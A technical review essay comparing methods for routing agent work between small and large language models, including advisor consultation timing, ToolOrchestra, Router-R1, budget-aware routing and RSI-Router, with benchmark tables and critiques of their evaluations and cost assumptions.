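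By default, executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. Anthropic tried adding a short reminder before the executor's second turn if it hadn't yet consulted the advisor. The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's.

A reminder can also come too early. Haiku consulted the advisor immediately in 98% of attempts with a reminder, and Sonnet in 74%. On tasks where the first consultation normally came at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. That early, the transcript gives the advisor little to work with, and the call can replace a better one later.

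The best time to ask for advice also depends on the task. A stricter prompt, which required asking for advice before changing any file, raised Haiku's pass rate on a coding benchmark by about 7.5 points but lowered accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark by about 4 points.

### An independent test of timing

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested consultation between two Google models, with Gemini 3 Flash at low effort as the executor and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort as the advisor. They built a controller called ARIA that takes the decision to consult away from the small model.

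ARIA can call the advisor before each new instruction to the executor, when progress stalls and just before the final answer. It classifies the situation by the stage of the task, whether the latest output contains an error and whether the advisor has already helped, which gives 24 possible situations. During training, it sometimes consults and sometimes doesn't, and it records the average value of

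*Y* − *κN*

for each choice in each situation. *Y* is 1 if the agent finally solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of consultations from that point on, and *κ* is a fixed charge for each. Afterwards, ARIA consults only in the situations where doing so had the higher average.

The researchers trained ARIA on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on 50 others, running each setup three times. The costs are for the whole test.

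| Who acts, and when Flash gets advice | Consultations per bug | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Advice at random moments | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Advice when the agent's orchestrator model asks | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Advice at every opportunity | at most 4 | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| Advice on a schedule based on Anthropic's guidance | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
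| Advice when ARIA chooses | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Advice at every opportunity, higher limit | at most 10 | 54.7% | $27.81 |
| Pro alone | none needed | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks than consulting at random times did, with about as many consultations. When the orchestrator model decided when to consult the advisor, it rarely did so, and 77% of its consultations came in the last third of the task. RouteLLM solved 30.0% of tasks with the same two models, at a cost of $25.03.

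ARIA's lead over the schedule based on Anthropic's guidance is less certain. ARIA succeeded ten more times in 150 attempts on the same 50 bugs, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 the two solved the same number of tasks. ARIA had also been trained on similar bugs, while the schedule was general.

Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that timing matters more than the amount of advice, but their results show that the amount matters too. With a limit of four calls, an agent that consults at every opportunity uses them up early and has none left for the final check, where ARIA made more than half of its calls. With a limit of ten, the same policy solved more bugs than ARIA but cost 26% more. Careful timing is therefore most useful when calls are scarce. On simulated customer-service tasks, ARIA made 82% of its calls in the middle of the task, so the best moments for coding don't carry over to other work.

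### Advice that the small model ignores

Even well-timed advice fails if the small model doesn't follow it. Sowietzki and colleagues classified ARIA's failed bug fixes and found that ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of them. Human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed that Flash had received relevant advice and hadn't acted on it. The problem was worst just before the final answer, when Flash ignored 36% to 40% of the advice. In customer service, the share stayed below 7%.

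A handover avoids this failure because the large model carries out its own plan. Anthropic tries to make the failure less common with a prompt that tells the executor to give advice serious weight and not to assume the advice is wrong just because the executor's own test passes. If the executor has found evidence that contradicts the advice, it should consult the advisor again and describe the conflict. Developers who suspect that the executor is ignoring advice need an advisor that returns readable text, because they can't compare encrypted advice with what the executor did next.

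### Limits and caching

Developers can cap the number of consultations in a turn, which may span several requests while the agent uses its tools. Calls beyond the cap return an error, and the executor continues without further advice. To limit consultations across a whole conversation, a developer has to count the calls and remove the tool when the limit is reached.

Another setting caps the length of each reply, including the reasoning. On a hard reasoning benchmark, a cap of 2,048 tokens reduced the average output to about a seventh with no detectable loss of quality, although with 40 questions per setting, the test could detect only a large loss. A cap of 1,024 tokens cut off about a tenth of the replies.

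Caching the advisor's transcript addresses part of Cognition's objection. Anthropic leaves caching off by default and says it starts to save money at about three consultations per conversation. The table shows why, using Opus 5.5's prices and hypothetical transcript lengths. It includes only the cost of reading the transcript.

| Consultation | Transcript length | Without caching | With caching |
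|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 tokens | 4.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 2 | 50,000 tokens | 20.0 cents | 20.2 cents |
| 3 | 60,000 tokens | 24.0 cents | 6.0 cents |
| Total | | 48.0 cents | 31.2 cents |

Writing to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary reading, so caching makes the first consultation more expensive. At the second, most of the transcript is new, so the advisor can reuse little. By the third, it can reuse 50,000 tokens at a twentieth of the normal price. If the transcript had barely grown between the first two consultations, caching would already have saved money by the second.

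The cache also has to last until the next consultation. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, notes that it normally expires after five minutes, and a long series of tests can take longer than that. Writing to a one-hour cache costs twice the ordinary price, so it can't save money when there are only two consultations.

### Small models that advise large ones

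Anthropic's tool requires the advisor to be at least as capable as the executor, but a small model can also advise a large one if it has learned something the large one doesn't know. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models by rewarding advice that improved another model's results. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%. Another, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut Gemini 3 Pro's average bug fix from 31.7 steps to 26.3 without lowering its success rate. Without training, a small model's advice lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax problems from 64.8% to 52.0%. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a trained advisor raised a financial research agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6% and its cost from $0.93 to $1.14 per query. The same agent, run at high effort without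 advice, scored 56.0% and cost $1.81 per query.

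## ToolOrchestra: training a small model to call larger ones

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) trains a small model to decide when to ask for help, whereas Anthropic's advisor tool relies on prompts for this. The small model, an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters, runs the whole task and calls larger models the same way it calls a search engine. The team, from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, includes Peter Belcak, who led NVIDIA's proposal to build agents from small models.

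ToolOrchestra trains the small model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Nobody has to label the right choice at each step. The model's resulting way of choosing is called its policy.

### What the orchestrator sees and calls

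The orchestrator starts with the user's question, any stated preferences about cost or tools, and a list of tools with their descriptions and inputs. Some are ordinary tools, such as web search, local document search and a Python interpreter. The others are language models, which in the tests included GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and several Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics or code.

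To describe a model, Su and colleagues ran it on ten training tasks and had another model summarise what it did well and badly. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, lists biology as a strength and chemical nomenclature as a weakness.

At each turn, the orchestrator reasons about what to do, calls one tool and reads the result. It has at most 50 turns. When the tool is a larger model, that model answers the request and never takes over the task.

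### The reward for two successful attempts

The orchestrator makes several attempts at each training task. A failed attempt earns nothing, however cheap it was. A successful one earns

Σ *preference weight* × *rescaled measure*

ToolOrchestra measures each attempt's success, cost, time and number of calls to each tool. It rescales each measure across attempts at the same task, so the cheapest attempt gets a cost score of 1 and the most expensive gets 0. Each measure has a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much the user cares about it.

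In this invented example, success has a weight of 1, cost has a weight of 0.4 and everything else has a weight of 0.

| Attempt | Result | Cost | Cost score | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solved | 8 cents | 0.75 | 1.3 | +0.53 |
| B | Solved | 20 cents | 0 | 1.0 | +0.23 |
| C | Failed | 4 cents | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average for the same task. It makes A's choices more likely, B's slightly more likely and C's less likely.

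Suppose that A and B were the only attempts. Both solved the task, and the formula excludes any measure on which all attempts are equal, so success doesn't affect their rewards. A gets 0.4 and B gets 0, and training makes B's choices less likely even though B solved the task. This is how the orchestrator learns to save money on tasks it can already do. However, the rescaled rewards don't reflect how much money is saved. If A had cost 19 cents instead of 8, the rewards would still be 0.4 and 0.

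Another weakness is that preferences about tools can't directly penalize the use of a tool, because no weight can be negative. In one example from the paper, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services. The weights are 1 for local search and two open models that the company can host, and 0 for everything else. An attempt that uses the local tools and also sends a file to an outside model is not directly penalized. A user who needs a guarantee that no files go to outside services can remove those tools from the list.

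### How the training tasks are made

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results a program can check, and few existing ones involve many tools. Su and colleagues had language models generate 4,063 such tasks in ten fields, including medicine, railways and restaurants. A model first wrote a database and a set of functions for each field, then wrote tasks, each with the correct sequence of function calls. Another model added complications to the tasks. The researchers discarded a task if the correct calls caused an error, if language models failed it eight times or if it required no action.

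In one task, a customer called Jasper wants to repeat last Monday's restaurant booking next Wednesday, with the same dishes and payment method. The orchestrator has to find the old order, check for a free table and for chefs who can cook each dish, make the booking, pay and add the points to Jasper's membership card. An attempt succeeds if it changes the right database entries, leaves the database in the correct final state and gives the customer any required information.

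The available tools and their prices vary from task to task, so the orchestrator can't succeed by memorising that one model is always best. Training also used an existing collection of reasoning questions.

### Which comparisons use the same tools

Su and colleagues tested the trained model, Orchestrator-8B, on three benchmarks: the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE); FRAMES, whose questions each draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The costs are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES.

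| Model running the task | Can call other models | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | no | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | yes | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | yes | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 cents |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | yes | 32.8% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 29.7 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | yes | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |

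The headline result is that Orchestrator-8B beats GPT-5 on HLE by 37.1% to 35.1%. There, GPT-5 had only the basic tools, while Orchestrator-8B could also call other models, including GPT-5 itself. The systems in the last five rows all had the same, larger set of tools. GPT-5 did much worse with that set, so it was harder for Orchestrator-8B to beat when it had only the basic tools. Orchestrator-8B's lead on τ²-Bench depends on the test set-up, because OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 and Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7%.

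The best test of the training is the comparison with Qwen3-8B, the model that Su and colleagues started from. With the same tools, the trained model scored 6.5 to 7.9 points higher and cost two-thirds less. Access to larger models improved accuracy more than the training did. Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% on HLE when it had only the basic tools and could not call larger models.

Training changed which models the orchestrator called. The table gives average calls per task over the three benchmarks.

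| Model running the task | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-32B | Other models | Search and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B mostly called GPT-5 for help, despite instructions to keep costs low. As the planner, GPT-5 mostly called GPT-5 mini, and Su and colleagues attribute its poor scores to this. Untrained planners can therefore rely too much on either the most expensive model or a cheap one.

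A smaller orchestrator can make the system more expensive. The version of *ToolOrchestra* submitted to ICLR reports that a 1.7B orchestrator scored 32.3% on HLE at 12.6 cents a question, and a 4B one scored 35.6% at 11.4 cents. The 8B version scored higher than both and cost less. These results don't support the argument on NVIDIA's developer blog that small models suit this job partly because they are "unburdened by excessive knowledge".

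### New models, prices and instructions

Su and colleagues also replaced the larger models with ones that Orchestrator-8B hadn't called in training, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Codestral 22B. Orchestrator-8B had to choose among them using only their descriptions. It scored 22.0% on HLE, 73.8% on FRAMES and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, higher than every untrained orchestrator with the same tools. But its cost rose to 34.8 cents, and all three scores were lower than those of GPT-5 with only basic tools, which cost 30.2 cents.

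Much of that drop comes from the new models themselves. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest of them, scored 19.8%, 63.5% and 46.0% at 76.2 cents when it worked alone with basic tools. Orchestrator-8B did better for less than half the price. The policy therefore carries over to new models, but it can't make up for losing a much better one.

The test with new prices was milder. Under another provider's price list, Orchestrator-8B's scores changed by at most 0.3 points and its cost fell to 7.5 cents. The other systems' costs fell by less than 10%, so the new prices can't have been very different. The test doesn't show how the orchestrator would respond if GPT-5's price halved.

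Users can also change the balance between cost and accuracy with a written instruction. Orchestrator-8B scored 39.2% on HLE at a cost of 25.7 cents when told to ignore cost, and 30.6% at 4.6 cents when told to work within a limited budget. A developer with an ordinary router would have to change λ or a threshold to get the same effect.

### Router-R1 reasons between calls

*Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) trained an even smaller model to alternate between reasoning and calling other models. The router, Qwen2.5-3B or Llama 3.2 3B, reads a factual question and decides whether to call another model. If so, it picks one of six, ranging from Mistral 7B to Mixtral 8x22B, and writes a question for it. The router then adds the reply to its history and reasons again. It can make at most four calls before it has to answer.

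With Qwen2.5-3B as the router, Router-R1 answered an average of 41.6% of questions correctly across seven datasets, compared with 33.8% when the same small model always made a single call to the largest of the six available models. However, that version was trained without a cost penalty. In one example, the first reply from Llama 3.1 70B included the birth dates of both film directors in the question, but Router-R1 called the same model again to ask for one of those dates.

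With a cost penalty, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

(1 − α) × *correctness* + α × *cheapness*

Correctness is 0 or 1, cheapness runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how much cost matters. The table averages four of the datasets. Costs are in the researchers' own units and count only the text generated by the called models.

| Policy | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always call the largest model | 30% | 20 |
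| Router-R1, α = 0 | 39% | 135 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.6 | 39% | 116 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.7 | 27% | 27 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.8 | 26% | 26 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.9 | 23% | 6 |

When α was 0.6 or lower, Router-R1 was more accurate on average than always calling the largest model but cost about six times as much. At 0.7 and 0.8, it was less accurate and still cost more. These averages don't support Zhang, Feng and You's conclusion that moderate values of α beat the alternatives on both accuracy and cost.

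The penalty did teach Router-R1 to try a smaller model first. For example, when given the question of where the father of the Inca ruler Topa Inca Yupanqui died, it called Llama 3.1 8B. That model couldn't answer, so Router-R1 called the 70B version, which correctly answered Cusco.

Adding two new models to the pool, with descriptions but no retraining, left accuracy almost unchanged. This is an easier test than ToolOrchestra's because the familiar models were still available. Router-R1 did poorly when RSI-Router later tested it on agent tasks.

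### Which choice earned the reward?

The reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, but it depends on many choices. An agent that chooses between two models at each of 20 steps has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of models. If it calls the large model at steps 3, 9 and 15 and succeeds, but only the call at step 9 was necessary, GRPO still gives every choice in the attempt the same credit, so all three calls become more likely. Training can identify the necessary call only over many attempts, as those with a large model at step 9 succeed more often and the other two calls make no difference.

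This difficulty is known as the credit assignment problem. The step-by-step tests in Yang and colleagues' TwinRouterBench avoid it but are expensive. *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Tsang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists limited supervision and the cost of computing as obstacles to training orchestrators.

Rewarding a correct final answer can also reinforce a mistake in reasoning. One of Router-R1's questions was which of two films had the director who died earlier. The replies it received dated one director's death to October 2017 and the other's to August 2018. Router-R1's output included the fact that the second director had died later, but still gave his film as the answer. The dataset lists that film as correct, so in training the attempt would have received the full reward for correctness.

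### How a policy collapses to one model

When success is rare, the easiest way for a model to raise its reward may be to spend less on wrong answers. With Router-R1's formula and α = 0.9, a wrong answer from the cheapest calls earns 0.9, while a right answer from the most expensive ones earns 0.1. In general, getting the answer right raises the reward only if it lowers the cheapness score by less than (1 − α)/α. That limit is 0.11 at α = 0.9. It falls from 0.67 at α = 0.6 to 0.43 at 0.7, which may explain why accuracy and spending both fell so sharply between those two values. Router-R1 cancels the other rewards when an answer has the wrong format, but a wrong answer in the right format is still rewarded for being cheap.

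ToolOrchestra removes this incentive by giving every failure the same reward of zero. If all the attempts at a task fail, none scores higher than another. Su and colleagues also discard batches in which the rewards barely differ. The drawback is that the orchestrator learns nothing from a task until at least one attempt succeeds.

*Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by first testing what each model can do. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to read an agent's recent steps and choose which model takes the next one, GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1, which costs five times as much per token. Before training, they ran every task five times with each GPT model alone and sorted the tasks into three groups.

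- **Easy:** the small model succeeds at least four times out of five.
- **Hard:** the small model is less reliable than that, but the large one can succeed.
- **Intractable:** the large model fails every time.

The router first learns from examples. For easy and intractable tasks, the example is a run that uses only the small model, since the large one would add cost without changing the result. For each hard task, the researchers made 20 runs that mixed the models at random in different proportions and kept the cheapest run that succeeded.

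Reinforcement learning then improves on these examples. A successful run earns a reward of 1, or 1.5 on a hard task, minus λ times its cost. The cost is rescaled so that the cheaper of the two single-model policies is 0 and the more expensive one is 1. The scale is set by cost rather than model size because the small model sometimes costs more in total, when it gets stuck and keeps going.

A hypothetical example shows how this prevents collapse. Three attempts at a hard task fail, with rescaled costs of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. With λ = 0.5, their rewards are 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Ordinary GRPO compares them with their average of −0.2, so the cheapest failure is 0.2 above average and training makes it more likely. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compare each run with the average or the saved example's reward, whichever is higher. If the example succeeded at a cost of 0.5, its reward is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. All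 three failures are at least 1.25 below that, so training makes them all less likely.

### Results with a limited number of large-model calls

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested the router on the simulated household ALFWorld, the simulated science experiments in SciWorld, and AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate apps such as email. The router solved over 63% of ALFWorld tasks, about the same share as GPT-4.1 alone, at 12.5 cents per task. Ordinary reinforcement learning did little better than random choice in ALFWorld and AppWorld.

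They also limited the number of calls to GPT-4.1 per task. The table shows the results for limits of 5 and 15 calls. SciWorld's scores measure average progress, and the others are success rates.

| Policy | ALFWorld, 5 | ALFWorld, 15 | SciWorld, 5 | SciWorld, 15 | AppWorld, 5 | AppWorld, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Large model until the limit, then small | 49.5 | 54.5 | 44.7 | 52.5 | 59.5 | 65.5 |
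| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.0 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| New method, high λ | 54.2 | 55.5 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| New method, low λ | 48.0 | 60.0 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Large model only, no limit | 63.5 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

On AppWorld, the high-λ router kept 82% of GPT-4.1's advantage over the small model with at most 5 large-model calls, whereas GPT-4.1 alone averaged about 19. The high-λ version did best under a limit of 5 calls and the low-λ version under a limit of 15, so a developer has to know the limit before choosing between them. The router's input includes the number of calls remaining, but its training didn't teach it to use them more sparingly as they run out.

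With the higher limit of 10 calls, simply using the large model first scored 64.9 on AppWorld, compared with 65.0 for the better version of the new method. Zhang, Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that getting the first steps right is often decisive. That interpretation fits what Ganz and colleagues found when a small model took over from a large one.

Asking a very capable model to choose which model to call worked less well when calls were unlimited. GPT-5 usually picked one model and used it for the whole task, so a policy can settle on a single model even without reinforcement learning for this job.

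In an analysis with no spending limit, the new method spent 52% of its money on hard tasks and 26% on intractable ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning spent 37.5% on intractable tasks. Intractable tasks made up 26% of all tasks, so even the new method spent as much on the average intractable task as on the average task overall.

The savings also leave out some costs. Sorting ALFWorld's 2,420 training tasks took 24,200 complete runs, plus 20 more for each hard task. Zhang, Xia and colleagues say this one-off expense pays for itself over millions of tasks, but it wouldn't for an agent that handles a few thousand tasks before its models change. They calculated the running costs from ordinary token prices, with no discount for text in the prompt cache. An agent that keeps switching models loses part of that discount, so the real saving is probably smaller.

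## RSI-Router: learning which subtasks a small model can take

*RSI-Router* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts an agent's steps into recurring subtasks, tests which model should take each one and writes instructions to help that model do it. Grouping the steps greatly reduces the number of possible assignments. If 20 steps fall into four kinds, and each kind always goes to the same one of two models, there are only 16 assignments to test instead of about a million. Each round of tests builds on the results of earlier rounds, which is why the name includes RSI, short for recursive self-improvement.

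### A bug fix with a fixed table

In the paper's example of fixing a software bug, the subtasks are locating the relevant code, writing the fix and verifying it. The large model takes the first two and the small model takes the third.

Before every step, the small model reads the bug report, the last three steps and the label it gave the previous step. It then names the next subtask, using a written definition of each subtask and rules for recognising it. The program looks up the model for that subtask in a fixed table and adds only the instructions written for that model and subtask. If verification fails and the agent has to edit the code again, the next label should return the work to the large model.

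The small model only has to classify the work that comes next. It doesn't have to detect that it is stuck, as it does in AgentCollab, or determine when to request advice. A wrong label can still do damage, for example if the small model gets an edit that the table reserves for the large one.

Giving verification to the small model is surprising, because in Yang and colleagues' tests, testing and debugging steps needed one of the two upper tiers more often than searching or editing steps did. The written instructions may partly compensate for the small model's weakness, or verification may be easier once a strong model has written the fix.

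### How the table is built

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, designs the routers. It starts with records of each model completing the training tasks alone, and then repeats four stages.

1. **Mine the subtasks.** Codex cuts the recorded trajectories into segments with a single objective, groups similar segments and writes a definition for each group. The small model then replays sampled runs and tries to name each subtask before the step happens. Codex rewrites the definitions that cause mistakes. In later rounds, it can also split or merge subtasks.
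2. **Propose assignments.** Codex writes four different tables of subtasks and models, and picks useful instructions from earlier rounds. The program runs each of these routers on training and validation tasks.
3. **Write instructions.** Codex compares each router's training runs with the large model's runs on the same tasks. It looks for failures and wasted actions, writes or revises the instructions, and has the program run the router again.
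4. **Keep the best routers.** The program compares all the routers so far on the validation tasks and keeps those on the Pareto frontier. The others go into an archive that Codex can use as examples of what to avoid.

The loop repeats because instructions can change which model is the right choice. A small model that fails at a subtask in one round may succeed in the next with guidance.

Li and colleagues ran six rounds. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the cheapest router that kept at least 95% of the large model's score saved 28.5% after the first round and 72.5% after the sixth. These savings were measured on the validation tasks, which the loop also used to select routers, so they are probably somewhat too high.

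### Results on five benchmarks

The large model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the small one was Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the score and the cost of running the whole test set. WebShop scores run from 0 to 1, and the others are success rates. "Random" means choosing either model with equal probability at every step.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek alone | Qwen alone | Random | RSI-Router | Saving against DeepSeek |
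|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 90.62%, $1.50 | 65.62%, $0.13 | 84.38%, $1.24 | 98.44%, $0.37 | 75.3% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 34.38%, $1.91 | 14.58%, $0.06 | 20.83%, $0.72 | 35.94%, $0.34 | 82.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.59, $0.75 | 0.48, $0.02 | 0.53, $0.34 | 0.61, $0.19 | 74.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 83.33%, $3.46 | 62.50%, $0.69 | 83.33%, $3.89 | 84.38%, $3.18 | 8.1% |
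| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.00%, $17.10 | 5.33%, $0.17 | 28.00%, $6.87 | 46.67%, $14.02 | 18.0% |

The savings average 51.7%, but they are smallest on the two most expensive benchmarks. The total bill for all five test sets falls by 27%, from $24.72 to $18.10.

Randomly switching between Qwen and DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified cost 12% more than using DeepSeek for everything, probably because Qwen made the history that DeepSeek had to read much longer. Qwen's assumed price per token was one-thirtieth of DeepSeek's, but it cost a fifth as much on these bugs, so it must have used roughly six times as many tokens.

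The test sets had 64 tasks for each of the first three benchmarks, 32 for SWE-bench Verified and 25 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three attempts per task. RSI-Router's lead is one extra success in 96 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and five in 75 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its lead on ALFWorld, 15 extra successes in 192 attempts, is harder to attribute to chance. The large savings on the three simulated environments are more convincing than the small gains in score.

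Li and colleagues also used the test set to choose which router to report. They tested every router left on the frontier and reported the cheapest that at least matched DeepSeek's score. Suppose five routers are all slightly worse than DeepSeek, and each has a 40% chance of matching it on a small test. If those chances are independent, at least one router will match it 92% of the time. A developer has to choose a router before seeing new tasks, so a fairer test would be to pick one router using the validation tasks and report only that router's test result. Li and colleagues applied the same rule to the competing methods, but it helps a method most when many of its routers score close to DeepSeek.

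### How much comes from the instructions

RSI-Router both chooses models and gives them instructions, but the DeepSeek baseline ran without instructions. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues removed the instructions and kept the model assignments. Scores fell by 12.4 points on ALFWorld, 11.5 on ScienceWorld and 7.4 on WebShop (with its scale converted to 0–100). Drops this large would leave the table's routers scoring lower than DeepSeek alone on all three benchmarks. The instructions would then account for the whole lead in score, and the routing for at least part of the saving.

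Removing the instructions raised scores on the two computer-based benchmarks, by 9.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also raised costs by an amount equal to about a third of DeepSeek's bill. Applying these score and cost changes to the routers in the table would give the following results.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek alone | RSI-Router | RSI-Router without instructions |
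|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 83%, $3.46 | 84%, $3.18 | 94%, $4.35 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40%, $17.10 | 47%, $14.02 | 57%, $19.82 |

Without the instructions, routing would cost more than DeepSeek alone on both benchmarks, so the savings seem to come from the instructions. They probably save money by discouraging redundant actions, but they probably also removed some useful checks. On SWE-bench Verified, the extra fixes would cost about 38 cents each. Most developers would pay that, so the cheaper router isn't obviously better.

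The most useful missing baseline would be a version of DeepSeek with its own instructions, which might also save money without needing a second model.

### Naming the subtask instead of judging its difficulty

Li and colleagues also gave Qwen the same context but asked it to judge how hard the next step was and choose which model should take it. Its average score was lower than random switching's on all five benchmarks. The two methods weren't compared at equal cost, so part of the gap could come from Qwen choosing itself too often. Giving the small model more than three steps of history didn't improve RSI-Router's scores, so a short history seems to be enough to recognise a subtask.

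Difficulty may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers on single questions. None did better than a random mix of two well-chosen models at the same cost, and the routers' choices were only weakly related to question difficulty. A strong model's advantage is largest on moderately hard questions, because both models tend to fail the hardest ones. Sending the second-hardest fifth of questions to the strong model gave accuracy 6.3 percentage points higher than sending the hardest fifth. RSI-Router avoids judging difficulty by testing each assignment on whole tasks.

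A router can recognise subtasks without calling a model. Khalil's *Subtask-Specific Routing* describes an experiment at LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different models. Simple rules classify each of an agent's commands as exploring, implementing or verifying, and the router changes phase only after two consecutive commands of a new kind. DeepSeek V4 Flash explores, Claude Opus 5 writes the changes and Claude Haiku 4.5 verifies them. In the RSI-Router example, by contrast, the large model also finds the code.

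On nine SWE-bench Verified tasks that both setups solved, the router cost $1.51 and Opus alone $2.82, even though the router made 205 model calls and Opus made 112. However, the router attempted 12 tasks for a total of $3.12, so the three tasks left out of the comparison cost more than the other nine combined. Khalil doesn't give Opus's cost for those three, so the advertised saving of 46% may not hold for the whole trial.

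### Why whole-task routers collapsed to one model

Several of the competing routers chose a model once per task and always chose the same one. GraphRouter, which represents tasks and models as a graph, matched DeepSeek's score and cost exactly on all five benchmarks. Avengers-Pro, which groups similar tasks and looks up which model did best on each group, matched them on three benchmarks, and RouteLLM matched them on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When Li and colleagues changed the weight on cost, some of these routers switched directly from sending everything to DeepSeek to sending everything to Qwen.

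This is partly reasonable given the options. Qwen succeeded in only 4 of its 75 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so a router that has to match DeepSeek's score there can give Qwen almost no whole tasks, even if Qwen could do some steps in many of them.

But routers also collapse when cheaper models would do just as well. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied how routers assign single benchmark questions among 11 models. As the budget grew, several routers sent nearly every question to GPT-4, although a perfect router would have needed it for fewer than 20%. Moslem and Kelleher list GraphRouter among the routers with this problem.

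Lai and colleagues trace routers' preference for expensive models to how routers score them. Each score combines the model's average quality with a part that depends on the question. If the average dominates, the router picks the strongest model even when a cheaper one would answer equally well. Their regression router preferred the more expensive model in 97.6% of such ties. The preference disappeared when they removed the average and kept only the part that depends on the question. The problem also occurred on the training questions, so a mismatch between training and test questions can't be the whole explanation.

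A router can also learn to choose a cheap model regardless of the question. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), one small model was the correct choice for 79.3% of the test questions, and all three versions of a trained router chose it almost every time. Removing the input features made almost no difference, so the router had learned only which model was most often the correct choice.

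The whole-task routers in the RSI-Router comparison had very little training data. They trained on 128 tasks for each of the three simulated environments and 64 for each of the other two benchmarks, whereas RouteLLM originally had about 65,000 votes. The comparison's version of FrugalGPT was unusual because its scorer read only the task, not the small model's answer, so its results are poor evidence about cascades that check completed work.

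### The assumed price of the small model

Li and colleagues used DeepSeek's official prices of $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. They assumed Qwen costs one-thirtieth as much ($0.01 and $0.04), based on the GPU-hours each model needed on their own hardware. DeepSeek took 25 to 99 times as many GPU-hours as Qwen across six combinations of input and output length. The ratios closest to 30 came mostly from long inputs, which are typical of agents.

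Customers who rent Qwen pay much more. Among the hosts listed on OpenRouter's *Qwen3.5-9B* page, the lowest standard price is $0.08 per million tokens read and $0.13 per million written. At those prices, Qwen alone would cost more than DeepSeek alone on SWE-bench Verified if it read at least two and a half tokens for each one it wrote. In the SymPy fix, the ratio was about 36 to 1. On ScienceWorld, where Qwen's runs were much shorter, it would cost about a quarter as much as DeepSeek.

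The hardware comparison may also exaggerate the gap. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, DeepSeek's model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Qwen has nine billion in total, so the two need similar amounts of computation to read a token. The measured difference probably comes largely from the eight GPUs that the larger model occupied while handling only 64 requests at a time. A provider with many more customers can spread the cost of those GPUs among them.

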